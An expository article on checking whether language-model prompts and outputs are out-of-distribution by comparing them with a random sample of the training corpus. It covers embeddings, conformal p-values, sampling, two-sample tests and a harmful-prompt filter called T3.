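# Testing whether a language model's prompts and outputs lie outside its training data by sampling the corpus

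## What does it mean for a prompt to lie outside the training distribution?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large collection of documents, the training corpus, until it predicts each piece of text well from what comes before. The model can often handle prompts that look new, but it is hard to say whether they are new, because nobody can read the whole corpus. A model that solves a puzzle may have worked out the solution, or its corpus may have contained the same puzzle or similar ones. Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* (OOD), a term from statistics, if it did not come from the probability distribution behind the training data. One practical check is to draw a random sample of the corpus and see how close the prompt, or the model's answer, is to anything in the sample. "OOD" covers at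 least three different questions, so it helps to know which one the check addresses before running it.

Language models belong to a wider class, generative sequence models, which assign probabilities to sequences and can produce new ones. The elements of the sequence are *tokens*: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one accordingly, appends it and repeats the step. The *prompt* is the text that the user supplies, and the *output* is what the model adds. Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

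$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

*Perplexity* adjusts this for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$. If the model gave each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as if every step were a choice among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means the model predicted the text well.

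Comparing two texts requires a different tool, the *embedding*, which is a vector computed from a text so that texts with similar content get nearby vectors. A text's nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from its embedding to the closest embedding in a given collection.

The *training distribution* is more of an idealisation, which nobody wrote down. Developers crawled, filtered and mixed documents to make the corpus, and if they repeated the procedure they would get a different corpus with much the same character. The training distribution is the probability distribution that both corpora would be samples from.

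### Three questions in one term

*Membership*, the simplest of the three, means that the text appears in the corpus. The answer is yes or no once we decide how much text must match and whether a changed comma matters. Membership does not account for reworded copies (semantic duplicates), which can be as useful to a model as the original.

*Density* is a matter of degree. It measures how much training text lies near a given text in embedding space. A prompt that is absent from the corpus can still have thousands of close neighbours in it.

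A prompt lies outside the training distribution if it came from a different process than the one that produced the corpus. The words alone may not be enough to tell, because two processes can produce the same words.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a stricter definition, calling a prompt OOD if it has probability zero under the pretraining distribution. Their example is a toy language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. No such string begins with "abaa", so that prompt has probability zero. They trained a small network on the language and gave it zero-probability prompts. In 43.7% of cases, its completions still kept the number of a's and b's equal. Two more models, one trained with extra helpful examples and one with misleading ones, had the same error on ordinary test data but followed this rule at very different rates.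 Ordinary test performance therefore doesn't show what a model will do after a zero-probability prompt, which is a good reason to find out whether a prompt has probability zero.

Web text contains typing errors, database dumps and random keystrokes, so it would be rash to assign any string zero probability under the training distribution. Reizinger and colleagues themselves treat a tiny but non-zero probability as the more realistic case. A prompt with zero probability under the training distribution must have come from a different source, but a prompt with positive probability may have too, even if the model assigns it a high probability.

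A prompt can appear in the training corpus and still have low density. Suppose a model's corpus consists of program code, but one programmer pasted the question "Why does my sourdough starter smell of nail varnish?" into a project's description as a joke. If a tester draws that question at random from the corpus, the prompt literally came from the training distribution. But its density is low because the corpus contains hardly any similar texts.

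Now suppose that the model's corpus is a broad crawl of the web and that the tester makes the question up. The exact wording appears nowhere in the crawl, and the question comes from a tester writing a test, not from the process that produced the corpus. Yet the crawl holds thousands of posts by worried bakers, so the density around the question is high. A test based on nearest-neighbour distance would be right about density in both cases but wrong about distribution, flagging the programmer's joke as foreign and accepting the tester's question.

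The tester's case also occurs with real datasets. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tried to tell datasets apart by distance in the embedding space of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They chose one dataset as the reference, set a cut-off that 95% of its texts passed, and measured the share of texts from a comparison dataset that also passed. With newsgroup posts as the reference and a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference as the comparison, the share was 0%. They then split a single news dataset by topic, using some topics as the reference and the others as the comparison. This time 84.5% of the comparison texts passed, so most of them lay as close to the reference set as its own texts did, even though it contained none of their topics.

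The same experiment shows how much density depends on the embedding, so a statement about density is incomplete unless it specifies the embedding. After Uppaal and colleagues trained RoBERTa further to classify the home texts, the foreign share fell from 84.5% to 46.5% in the news split and rose from 0% to 41% in the split between newsgroup posts and inference pairs, even though the texts were the same.

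### One prompt, many prompts, and outputs

A distribution describes a source of prompts, so a set of prompts can reveal a difference from the training distribution that a single prompt cannot. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on correctly nested strings of 32 round and square brackets. Each opening bracket in the training data was square with probability 0.2. For their out-of-distribution prompts, which were unfinished strings of 25 to 31 brackets, they raised that probability to 0.8. The model had reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution, and it completed 94.23% of the out-of-distribution prompts correctly.

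Both sources are known here, so we can calculate how strongly a given prompt favors one over the other. Each square opening bracket is four times as likely under the OOD source as under the training distribution, and each round one is a quarter as likely. A prompt with $s$ square and $r$ round opening brackets is therefore $4^{s-r}$ times as probable under the OOD source. With ten square and four round, the factor is 4,096. With seven of each it is 1, so the prompt is no evidence about which source it came from, even though the experimenters drew it from the OOD source. A hundred such prompts together would leave no reasonable doubt, because about 80% of their opening brackets would be square. Nobody has these probabilities outside toy languages, but it is still much easier to support the claim that a benchmark differs from the corpus than the claim that a single question does.

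An unusual prompt is also different from an unusual output. The prompt's rarity concerns $p(x)$, the probability of the prompt itself, while the output's rarity concerns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of that output given that prompt. An everyday request for homework help can lead to a proof that nobody has written before, and a line of gibberish can lead to a polite request to rephrase, which is a very common kind of text. A claim that a model produced something new therefore has to be checked against the output, even when the prompt is strange.

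The distinction blurs a little while the model is writing, because every token it adds becomes input for the next step. If it produces an odd stretch of output, it must continue from odd text, even when the user's prompt was ordinary. Botta and colleagues designed part of their method around this problem. A small network, the verifier, checks the text as it grows. When it rejects a token, the method erases the last few tokens and replaces them with the ones the model rates most probable, to return to a more familiar beginning. On 10,000 fresh out-of-distribution bracket prompts, the method made about 179 errors on average, against about 246 without the refilling step. This result fits the idea that unfamiliar beginnings cause mistakes but doesn't prove it, since always taking the most probable token also avoids some of the errors caused by random sampling.

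### Which training data?

Developers usually train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous corpus. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Each stage has its own distribution of sequences. For example, customer complaints followed by courteous replies in a fixed format might be rare in pretraining but make up all of the fine-tuning data. The same prompt can therefore be OOD for one stage but not for another, so the term is ambiguous unless the stage is named.

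In a footnote, Uppaal and colleagues define "in-distribution" relative to the downstream dataset that a user wants to classify, not RoBERTa's pretraining data. Their 0% result shows that inference pairs lie far from newsgroup posts, but it is no evidence that such sentences were rare in pretraining. RoBERTa may have processed many of them.

### Out-of-distribution by assumption

Botta and colleagues could control how far prompts were from the training data in their experiments with the bracket model. They had no such control in their experiment with CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for program code. They acknowledge that they lack a precise way to set how far out of distribution a prompt is for real language models.

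The task was to write eight test cases for a short Python function that appends an item to a list. The function had a nonsense name such as "knk" or "ovs" in the ordinary prompts, and a misleading name such as "add" or "exp" in the prompts that the authors labelled OOD. They assumed that a mismatch between name and behaviour was enough to make a prompt OOD, and they checked this by looking at accuracy. With ordinary sampling, the share of distinct correct test cases fell from 0.660 on the ordinary prompts to 0.606 on the prompts labelled OOD.

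This is weak evidence because the standard errors of the two figures are 0.042 and 0.034, so if the runs were independent, the drop of 0.054 is about as large as its own standard error. Even a larger drop would not have shown that the prompts were OOD, because a misleading name can confuse a model whether or not such names are common in the corpus. The check is also circular as a way to study how models perform on OOD prompts. If a prompt counts as OOD only when accuracy falls, then an unfamiliar prompt that the model handles well will never be counted.

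No one compared the "in-distribution" prompts with the pretraining corpus either. Python programmers quite often write a function called "add" that puts an item into a list, and a sample of real code may well contain more of those than list functions called "knk", so the labels could be the wrong way round. The ten misleading names were new in the sense that they had not occurred in the verifier's training set, which is separate from CodeLlama's and far smaller. This does not affect the paper's main results, which concern the verifier, but it shows how a prompt can be labeled OOD without anyone checking it against the pretraining corpus.

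### Does the concept have a shape at all?

One contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, doubts that "outside the training distribution" has a clear meaning for language models. The contributor grants that the idea makes sense for an image classifier trained only on dogs and shown a cat, or for a network fitted to a curve at positive numbers and tested at negative ones. But strings of tokens have no such natural order. Practically every token appears in the training data, and models can respond sensibly to strings that are almost certainly new. If a user invents a noun, defines it as a noisy pink object made of glass, and asks what happens when somebody drops it, a chatbot will answer that it probably breaks. Measuring perplexity seems circular to this contributor, because it defines unfamiliar text as text that is unfamiliar to the model. Others on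 the forum add that any real task resembles the training data in some respects and differs from it in others, so "outside" means little unless the respect is specified.

The doubters accept clear cases at the extremes, such as a single word repeated more than a thousand times. They object to the idea of a single boundary between the familiar and the new, and that objection succeeds. It is weaker against the separate questions of membership and density. Membership has a definite answer for anyone with access to the corpus, and density has a definite answer relative to a stated corpus and embedding.

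The remaining doubt is about the choice of embedding. Suppose the baker with the smelly starter asks for an answer that never uses the letter "e". An embedding that mostly tracks topic will place the request among thousands of ordinary baking questions, even though the difficult part, avoiding the letter, may have hardly any precedent in the corpus.

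## How is a prompt tested against a random sample of the corpus?

The embedding is only one of several choices a tester has to make before comparing a prompt with the corpus. The whole test runs like this:

1. Choose the training stage, and with it the corpus.
2. Cut the documents into segments of a fixed maximum length.
3. Draw two random samples of segments. The *reference sample* is what the prompt gets compared with, and the *calibration sample* is for finding out which distances are normal for the corpus's own text.
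4. Compute embeddings for both samples and the prompt, with the same model and the same preparation.
5. Measure the distance from the prompt to its nearest neighbour in the reference sample, then do the same for every calibration segment.
6. Rank the prompt's distance among the calibration distances, which gives a p-value.

Here, "OOD" means that the prompt has a low p-value, so it lies farther from the reference sample than nearly all of the corpus's own text does. The test therefore mostly measures how dense the corpus is near the prompt under one embedding.

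### Cutting the corpus into segments

A model trained in three stages needs three tests, one for each stage. The reinforcement learning corpus includes text that the model wrote during training, which a tester can sample only if the developer saved it.

Documents range from a one-line comment to a novel, so they are split into segments before being embedded. Embedding models accept inputs of limited length, and a single vector for a whole novel would not be close to a question about one scene in it. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) point out in *LMD3* that if the whole corpus is one segment, there is nothing to compare, and if each token is a segment, only word frequencies remain. They studied the Deduplicated Pile, a public corpus of about 134 million documents on which other researchers had trained the language model Pythia. They split it into about 3.5 billion segments of 50 words,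 starting a new one every 40 words so that neighbours share ten. Without this overlap, a sentence that straddles a cut would be whole in neither segment, and the search could miss it.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the segment length of 50 somewhat arbitrary. They think it is probably critical to the outcome, but they lacked the computing power to try others. An "OOD" result therefore applies only to the segment length and embedding used.

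### Drawing the two samples

Billions of segments do not fit into a computer's memory, and the tester may not know in advance how many there are. *Reservoir sampling* solves both problems in one pass. The tester keeps the first $m$ segments as a reservoir, then admits each later segment, number $i$, with probability $m/i$. Each admitted segment replaces a randomly chosen member of the reservoir. With $m=10{,}000$, the 20,000th segment has a 1 in 2 chance of admission, and the billionth has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

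Late segments seem to be at a disadvantage, but early ones have to survive more replacements, and the two effects cancel. Suppose that each of the first $i-1$ segments is in the reservoir with probability $m/(i-1)$. The newcomer enters with probability $m/i$ and evicts any particular member with probability $1/m$, so the probability that an earlier segment is still there afterwards is

$$\frac{m}{i-1}\left(1-\frac{m}{i}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\right)=\frac{m}{i-1}\cdot\frac{i-1}{i}=\frac{m}{i}$$

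This is the newcomer's probability too. At the end of a corpus of $N$ segments, every segment has had the same chance, $m/N$.

A plain random sample contains little from small sources. If chess games make up 0.1% of the corpus, a sample of 10,000 segments will hold only about ten to compare a chess question with. *Stratified* reservoir sampling keeps a separate reservoir for each source, so the tester can draw 1,000 segments each of chess, code, news and so on. This is fine for the reference sample, but the calibration sample has to keep the corpus's true proportions, or the tester has to reweight it, because the p-value is meant to be a share of the corpus's text. If the developer ran some sources through training several times, segments from those sources should count that many times.

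The result also depends on whether the tester samples by document or by token. In a corpus of 99 forum posts, each one segment long, and a novel of 2,000 segments, a tester who picks a random document and then a random segment within it will draw from the novel 1% of the time, compared with 95% for a tester who picks segments directly. Models train on tokens, so the second sample is closer to what the model learned from, as long as the segments are about equally long. A tester who can only sample whole documents can get the same effect by choosing them with probability proportional to their length.

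The two samples should not share documents. If chapter 3 of a novel is in the reference sample and chapter 4 is in the calibration sample, the chapter 4 segments will have unusually close neighbours. The calibration distances will then be too small, and a prompt from outside the corpus will look more foreign than it is. An easy fix is to assign each document at random to one half of the corpus before sampling, then draw the reference sample from one half and the calibration sample from the other.

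### Measuring the distance

Most embedding comparisons use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If all vectors have length 1, the squared straight-line distance equals $2(1-\cos)$, so both measures pick the same nearest neighbour.

Some testers average the distance over several neighbours. Tkachenko and Mueller recommend this for images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Embeddings or Predictions*, and report that the exact number of neighbours matters little. Averaging makes the score less sensitive to a single near-copy of the prompt. A tester who wants to know whether the corpus contains anything like the prompt needs to find that near-copy, so the distance to the single nearest neighbour is a more direct score. Testers can also use kernel density estimation, which adds up similarities to many reference points, or Mahalanobis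 distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data relative to their spread.

The choice of embedding determines which training example counts as nearest. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, looked up the closest training example for each test item in eleven datasets, once with a general-purpose embedding and once with an embedding from a model fine-tuned for the task. In one dataset, WinoGrande, the task is to work out which of two people a blank in a sentence refers to. For an item about Megan borrowing Jessica's deodorant, the nearest example under the general embedding was a sentence in which Elena asks Erin for deodorant. Under the task-specific embedding, it was a sentence in which Natalie, who has an ant problem, calls Elena for help, which is on a different topic but poses the same kind of puzzle.

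Kambhatla and colleagues also tried answering each test item by copying the label of its nearest training example. With a general embedding, this method identified the topic of 89.8% of news articles correctly, against 25.7% for random guessing. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, it scored 51.8%, against 49.6% for random guessing. The neighbours found by a general embedding are therefore informative about topic but nearly useless for solving pronoun puzzles. The same problem affects a test of the baker's request for an answer without the letter "e". A tester who cares about the type of task should repeat the test with a second embedding chosen to capture task type.

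### From a distance to a p-value

Suppose the prompt's nearest-neighbour distance is 0.41. We can interpret that number only by comparing it with the distances of ordinary corpus text, which the calibration sample provides. We write $s_1,\dots,s_n$ for the calibration distances and $s$ for the prompt's distance.

Now assume that the prompt came from the same process as the calibration segments. Then the $n+1$ distances are *exchangeable*: shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, so nothing marks out the prompt's distance as special. Leaving ties aside, it is equally likely to be the largest, the second largest, and so on down to the smallest. The chance that it is among the $r$ largest is $r/(n+1)$. If $c$ calibration distances are at least as large as the prompt's, the prompt has rank $c+1$ from the top, so the p-value is

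$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the prompt itself. Without it, a prompt more distant than every calibration segment would get $p=0$, implying that corpus text could never be that distant, which no finite sample can establish. Ties can only raise $p$, which makes the test more conservative. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the same formula with the direction reversed, so that small scores mark the outliers.

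If 11 of 999 calibration segments are at least as distant as the prompt, then $p=(1+11)/(999+1)=0.012$. A random piece of corpus text would get a p-value this low about 1.2% of the time. The p-value isn't the probability that the prompt is in-distribution, because that also depends on how common foreign prompts are. The lowest possible p-value with 999 calibration segments is 0.001.

When there are no ties, the guarantee is nearly exact as well as safe. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration scores, the bounds are equal at the 1% level, so genuine corpus text gets a p-value of 0.01 or less exactly 1% of the time.

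*ConfHit* (2026) requires the score to be fixed without looking at the calibration data or the test point. This is the other reason for using two samples. The tester defines the score with the reference sample and only applies it to the calibration sample. The condition is easy to break in practice. For example, if a tester tries five embeddings on a prompt and reports the one with the lowest p-value, the guarantee no longer holds.

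Exchangeability is false for most prompts because, like the sourdough question, someone wrote them instead of drawing them at random from the corpus. The p-value is still useful because it puts the prompt's isolation on a scale that means the same thing for every corpus and embedding. A p-value of 0.5 means only that about half of the corpus's own text is at least as isolated as the prompt.

Junk in the corpus can keep the test from detecting a foreign prompt. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that outliers in a calibration sample tend to get large scores themselves, which inflates the p-values and makes the test miss real outliers. If 3% of a web corpus consists of encoded files and random keystrokes with no close neighbours, any prompt less isolated than those gets a p-value above 0.03, however odd it is compared with readable text. The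 tester can remove the junk from the calibration sample, but the junk is part of the training distribution, so the test would then only show whether the prompt is unusual compared with the readable part of the corpus.

### Many prompts, one calibration sample

Suppose a tester checks 200 prompts and flags those with $p\le 0.01$. If all 200 are in-distribution, each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms is $200\times 0.01=2$, and the chance of at least one is about 85%. Two flagged prompts are therefore no evidence that the set contains any out-of-distribution prompts.

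An unlucky calibration sample can also push the expected number of false alarms above two. Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, while a tester draws one sample and reuses it. For a fixed sample, the true false-alarm rate at level $\alpha$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 999 segments and a 1% level, the distribution is Beta(10, 990), and the true rate is between roughly 0.5% and 1.6% for nine testers out of ten. On 200 prompts, they would expect between one and three false alarms. The relative spread shrinks with the square root of $n\alpha$, so halving it takes four times as many calibration segments.

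Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of testers, say 90%, given the sample each one has. The adjustment makes the test somewhat less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration points, one version raises the lowest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

Another option is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the 200 p-values from low to high, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\times q/200$, and flags the first $k$ prompts, where $q$ is the highest false discovery rate you are willing to accept. The p-values depend on each other because they share a calibration sample, and this sort of dependence can invalidate such procedures. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the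 false discovery rate here, again on average over calibration samples. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derived upper bounds on the share of false alarms itself instead of its average.

With $q=10\%$, the cut-off for $k$ flagged prompts is $0.0005k$, so the prompt with $p=0.012$ can be flagged only if at least 23 others are flagged too. Even a prompt with the lowest possible value, 0.001, can be flagged only with at least one other. To be able to flag just one prompt out of 200 at this rate, a tester needs at least 1,999 calibration segments.

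### Testing a set of prompts as a whole

Suppose a benchmark has 200 baking questions, each with many neighbours in a web corpus and a p-value around 0.5. The test above will flag few or none of them. But 200 random draws from the web would almost never all be about baking, so the set as a whole was clearly not drawn at random from the training distribution.

Combining the individual p-values would not reveal this, since each of them is ordinary. It could also raise too many false alarms. Fisher's method, the usual way to combine p-values, adds up their logarithms and assumes that they are independent, but p-values that share a calibration sample are not. Bates and colleagues calculated that with three times as many prompts as calibration segments, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. For 200 prompts and 999 segments, their formula gives about 6.7%.

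The tester needs a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two collections of texts come from the same distribution. In one kind, the tester mixes the 200 prompts with 200 random corpus segments, trains a simple classifier on half of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If both collections come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than guess. On 200 held-out texts, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so 60% would be suspicious.

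Another kind, *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares average similarities. Let $\kappa(x,y)$ be a similarity between two embeddings, $x$ and $x'$ two different prompts, and $y$ and $y'$ two different corpus segments. The squared discrepancy is

$$\text{average of }\kappa(x,x')+\text{average of }\kappa(y,y')-2\times\text{average of }\kappa(x,y)$$

If the two collections have the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. For the baking questions, the averages might be 0.30 among prompts, 0.10 among corpus segments and 0.12 between the two, which gives $0.30+0.10-0.24=0.16$.

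Whether 0.16 is large depends on the sample sizes and the similarity function. A *permutation test* can determine this without further theory. It pools the texts, then shuffles the labels "prompt" and "corpus" 999 times, recomputing the discrepancy after each shuffle. If the true labelling gives a larger value than all 999 shuffles, $p=1/1000$, by the same ranking argument as for a single prompt. The classifier test works the same way, except that each shuffle requires retraining the classifier.

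Another version of the test, published by Mark Schilling in 1986, uses nearest neighbours. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) discusses it. The test pools both collections and counts how often a text and its close neighbours come from the same collection. If both collections have the same distribution, the expected share is about one half when they are equally large, but $0.1^2+0.9^2=0.82$ with 200 prompts and 1,800 corpus segments. A high share alone therefore doesn't show that the collections differ.

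With enough prompts, two-sample tests can detect small differences, and hardly any benchmark is a random draw from the web, so nearly all benchmarks will fail. Failing supports the claim that a benchmark follows a different distribution from the corpus, but not that its questions were new to the model.

### How formatting produces a false "OOD"

All of these tests respond to any difference between the prompts and the corpus segments, including differences that the tester introduced. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a rule that catches many of the introduced differences: a text that occurs in both the query set and the corpus must get the same vector both times, up to rounding error. If the distance between the two copies is larger than that, something in the preparation is wrong.

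Differences in length are the most common cause of misleading distances. An eight-word question can lie far from every 50-word segment simply because the segments contain more text. Fixing the number of words doesn't fully solve this, because 50 "words" might be 50 web addresses. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their segments still varied a good deal in length and, for their perplexity plots, kept only those between 250 and 350 characters.

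Splitting a long prompt into segments can also raise the false-alarm rate. If segments are 50 words long and a new one starts every 40 words, a 210-word prompt gives five segments. If the tester reports the most distant of the five, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate per segment can have a rate of up to 5% for the whole prompt, because any of the segments can trigger a false alarm. The tester can correct for this by drawing 210-word passages for calibration, cutting them the same way and taking the most distant segment of each.

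Chat models add a *chat template*, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, often preceded by a block of standing instructions. Few pretraining documents contain these, so embedding the full string shifts every prompt away from the pretraining corpus. The tester therefore has to remove the template before comparing prompts with that corpus. If the comparison is with a fine-tuning corpus in chat format, the template has to stay on both the prompts and the sampled documents. Benchmarks have templates too. Questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, usually come with a header that announces multiple-choice questions on a given subject, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues put their fine-tuning data into the same format.

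Segmentation also creates differences between corpus samples and prompts. A window cut every 40 words usually begins mid-sentence, while a prompt begins with a capital letter and often ends with a question mark. A classifier can distinguish the two with high accuracy from these cues alone. Line breaks, curly quotation marks, leftover web code and different ways of writing formulas have similar effects.

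A good control is to prepare 1,000 fresh corpus segments exactly as if a user had typed them and compute their p-values. About ten should be at or below 0.01. If 150 are, the preparation is at fault, and the prompts' p-values can't be trusted until it is fixed.

### A recent use: filtering harmful prompts

Ganguly and colleagues apply much the same idea to safety. Their filter for harmful prompts, T3, learns only from harmless prompts and flags whatever lies too far from them, whereas most such filters learn from examples of harm. The reference data are about 40,000 texts, mostly from public collections of instructions and conversations such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

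T3 embeds each text with three different models and computes four numbers per model. The first two use a ball around each reference text that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference texts. *Precision* records whether the new prompt falls into any of these balls, and *density* counts how many. The other two use a ball around the prompt that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the test batch. *Recall* is the share of reference texts inside that ball, and *coverage* records whether there are any. A statistical model fitted to these twelve numbers for harmless text then scores how unusual the prompt's numbers are. This step serves the same purpose as the calibration sample, but it gives a score rather than a p-value with a guarantee.

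On two sets of offensive social media posts, OffensEval and Davidson, the better version of T3 had error rates of 2.0% and 3.5%. Ganguly and colleagues compare these with 75.2% and 61.7% for the "best baseline", a filter called DuoGuard. But Google's Perspective API did better than DuoGuard in their own results table, with 51.7% and 10.7%. T3 still has lower error rates than Perspective on both sets, but on Davidson the difference is a factor of three instead of almost eighteen. On a third set, CivilComments, Perspective did slightly better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

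These percentages seem to be the share of harmful prompts that get through when the filter lets through 95% of the safe ones. The paper instead defines them as the share of safe prompts that the filter flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. But one experiment used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and its reported rate of 4.35% is 2 out of 46 and not a whole number out of 250. A lower percentage is better under either definition.

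Plain nearest-neighbour distance did badly in the same experiments, with error rates of 90% on OffensEval and 94% on Davidson. On AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, it ranked a random harmful prompt as more unusual than a random safe one only 42% of the time, worse than chance. Perhaps this is because AdvBench and much of the reference data consist of short instructions, and the embedding reflects that shared form more strongly than the harm.

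T3's advantage depends heavily on the test batch. With precision and density alone, its error rates were about 20 to 35%, and adding recall and coverage cut them to about 1 to 2%. Those two features use a ball around each prompt whose size depends on the other prompts being tested. A baking question gets a wide ball if the other prompts are poems, but a narrow one, which may contain no reference text, if they are 200 other baking questions. So T3 is partly a two-sample test, and its results don't show how well it would judge a single prompt on its own.

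The filter may also be detecting genre. The harmful texts in OffensEval and Davidson are social media posts, while the safe ones are mostly instructions to an assistant. Results were mixed when the harmful and safe texts came from the same collection. On OR-Bench, which pairs toxic prompts with harmless ones that look risky, T3 had error rates of 22 to 25%, compared with 15% for LlamaGuard, an existing filter.

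The biggest difference from the test described above is the reference data. Ganguly and colleagues' 40,000 texts are curated examples of acceptable use, not a random sample of what any particular model trained on. As with the newsgroup posts used as a reference earlier, a prompt's distance from these texts is no evidence that it was rare in pretraining. One of Ganguly and colleagues' experiments shows how much the results depend on the reference data. They used a set of preferred chatbot replies as the reference and tried to detect the rejected replies from the same dataset, but the preferred replies themselves contained a lot of profanity. Neither T3 nor any other method they tried did significantly better than chance.

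## How much of the corpus can a random sample miss?

Even a properly random reference sample leaves out most of the corpus. If a tester finds nothing close to a prompt, either the corpus contains nothing close or the sample happened to miss it. The chance of a miss depends on the fraction $f$ of the corpus in the sample, and on the number $k$ of corpus segments that are similar enough to the prompt to count as a match. Each of those segments stays out of the sample with probability $1-f$, so the chance that all of them stay out is

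$$(1-f)^k\approx e^{-fk}$$

The formula assumes that each segment is sampled independently. This isn't quite true in a sample of fixed size, because each segment included leaves one fewer place for the others, but the difference is negligible in a corpus of billions of segments.

| Similar segments in the corpus | Missed by a 0.1% sample | Missed by a 1% sample | Missed by a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
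| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% | practically never |

The expected number of matches in the sample is $fk$. When $fk$ is 1, the sample contains no matches 37% of the time, and $fk$ has to reach 3 for that probability to fall to 5%.

A 1% sample is large for this kind of work. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used a 1% sample of the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cut the Deduplicated Pile into 3.5 billion segments, so a sample of 10,000 segments would be about 0.0003% of that corpus.

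### The rule of three

We can also put the result as a bound on the share of the corpus that matches. If that share is $q$, then $n$ random draws all fail to match with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-q)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is about $-q$, so

$$q\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if $n$ draws produce no match, the 95% upper bound on the matching share is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. For example, a surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can't rule out a death rate of 1%.

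For a sample of 10,000 segments, the bound is 0.03%, or about one million segments in a corpus of 3.5 billion. At 40 new words per segment, the sample could miss as much text similar to the prompt as would fill 400 novels of 100,000 words each.

The 95% means that if the share were above 0.03%, fewer than 5% of samples would contain no match. It is not the probability that the share is below 0.03%. The tester also has to decide what counts as a match before looking at the results. The bound applies to a single prompt. If a tester finds no match for any of 200 prompts and wants 95% confidence that all 200 bounds hold, the 3 has to be replaced with $\ln(200/0.05)\approx 8.3$. This raises the number of matching segments the sample could have missed to 2.9 million per prompt.

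Stratified samples need a separate bound for each source. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 segments from every source, and the web pages make up 2 billion segments. If none of the 1,000 sampled web segments matches, 0.3% of all the web segments, or 6 million, could still match.

The rule of three depends only on $n$, so it is too pessimistic when the sample is a large part of the corpus. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries in a city, where a count of zero is stronger evidence if 99% of the population has answered than if 10% has. The formula $(1-f)^k$ accounts for the fraction sampled. If the corpus contained only one similar segment, a 99% sample would miss it 1% of the time.

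### How much text is of a kind not yet seen?

The rule of three bounds how much of the corpus matches the prompt. A tester may also want to know how much of the corpus belongs to any kind of text that the sample lacks, which statisticians call the *missing mass*. It can be estimated by dividing the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the sample by the sample size. Alan Turing and his co-worker I. J. Good found this method while breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

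Suppose a sample of 20 segments has nine news reports, five pieces of code, four recipes, one chess game and one sonnet. Two kinds occur only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that about $2/20=10\%$ of the corpus is something other than news, code, recipes, chess and sonnets.

This works because any segment in the sample can be treated as a new draw and compared with the other 19. It is of an unseen kind exactly when it is the only one of its kind, which is true of two of the 20 segments. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass for a sample of 19, but *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) shows that the average error from this is at most $1/n$, and that the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate is at most $\sqrt{7/n}$. The second bound is 2.6 percentage points for 10,000 segments but 59 points for 20, so the example above only illustrates the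 arithmetic.

An unlucky sample can miss more of the corpus than average, but rarely much more. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, after 10,000 draws, the missing mass has less than a 2% chance of exceeding its average by two percentage points or more.

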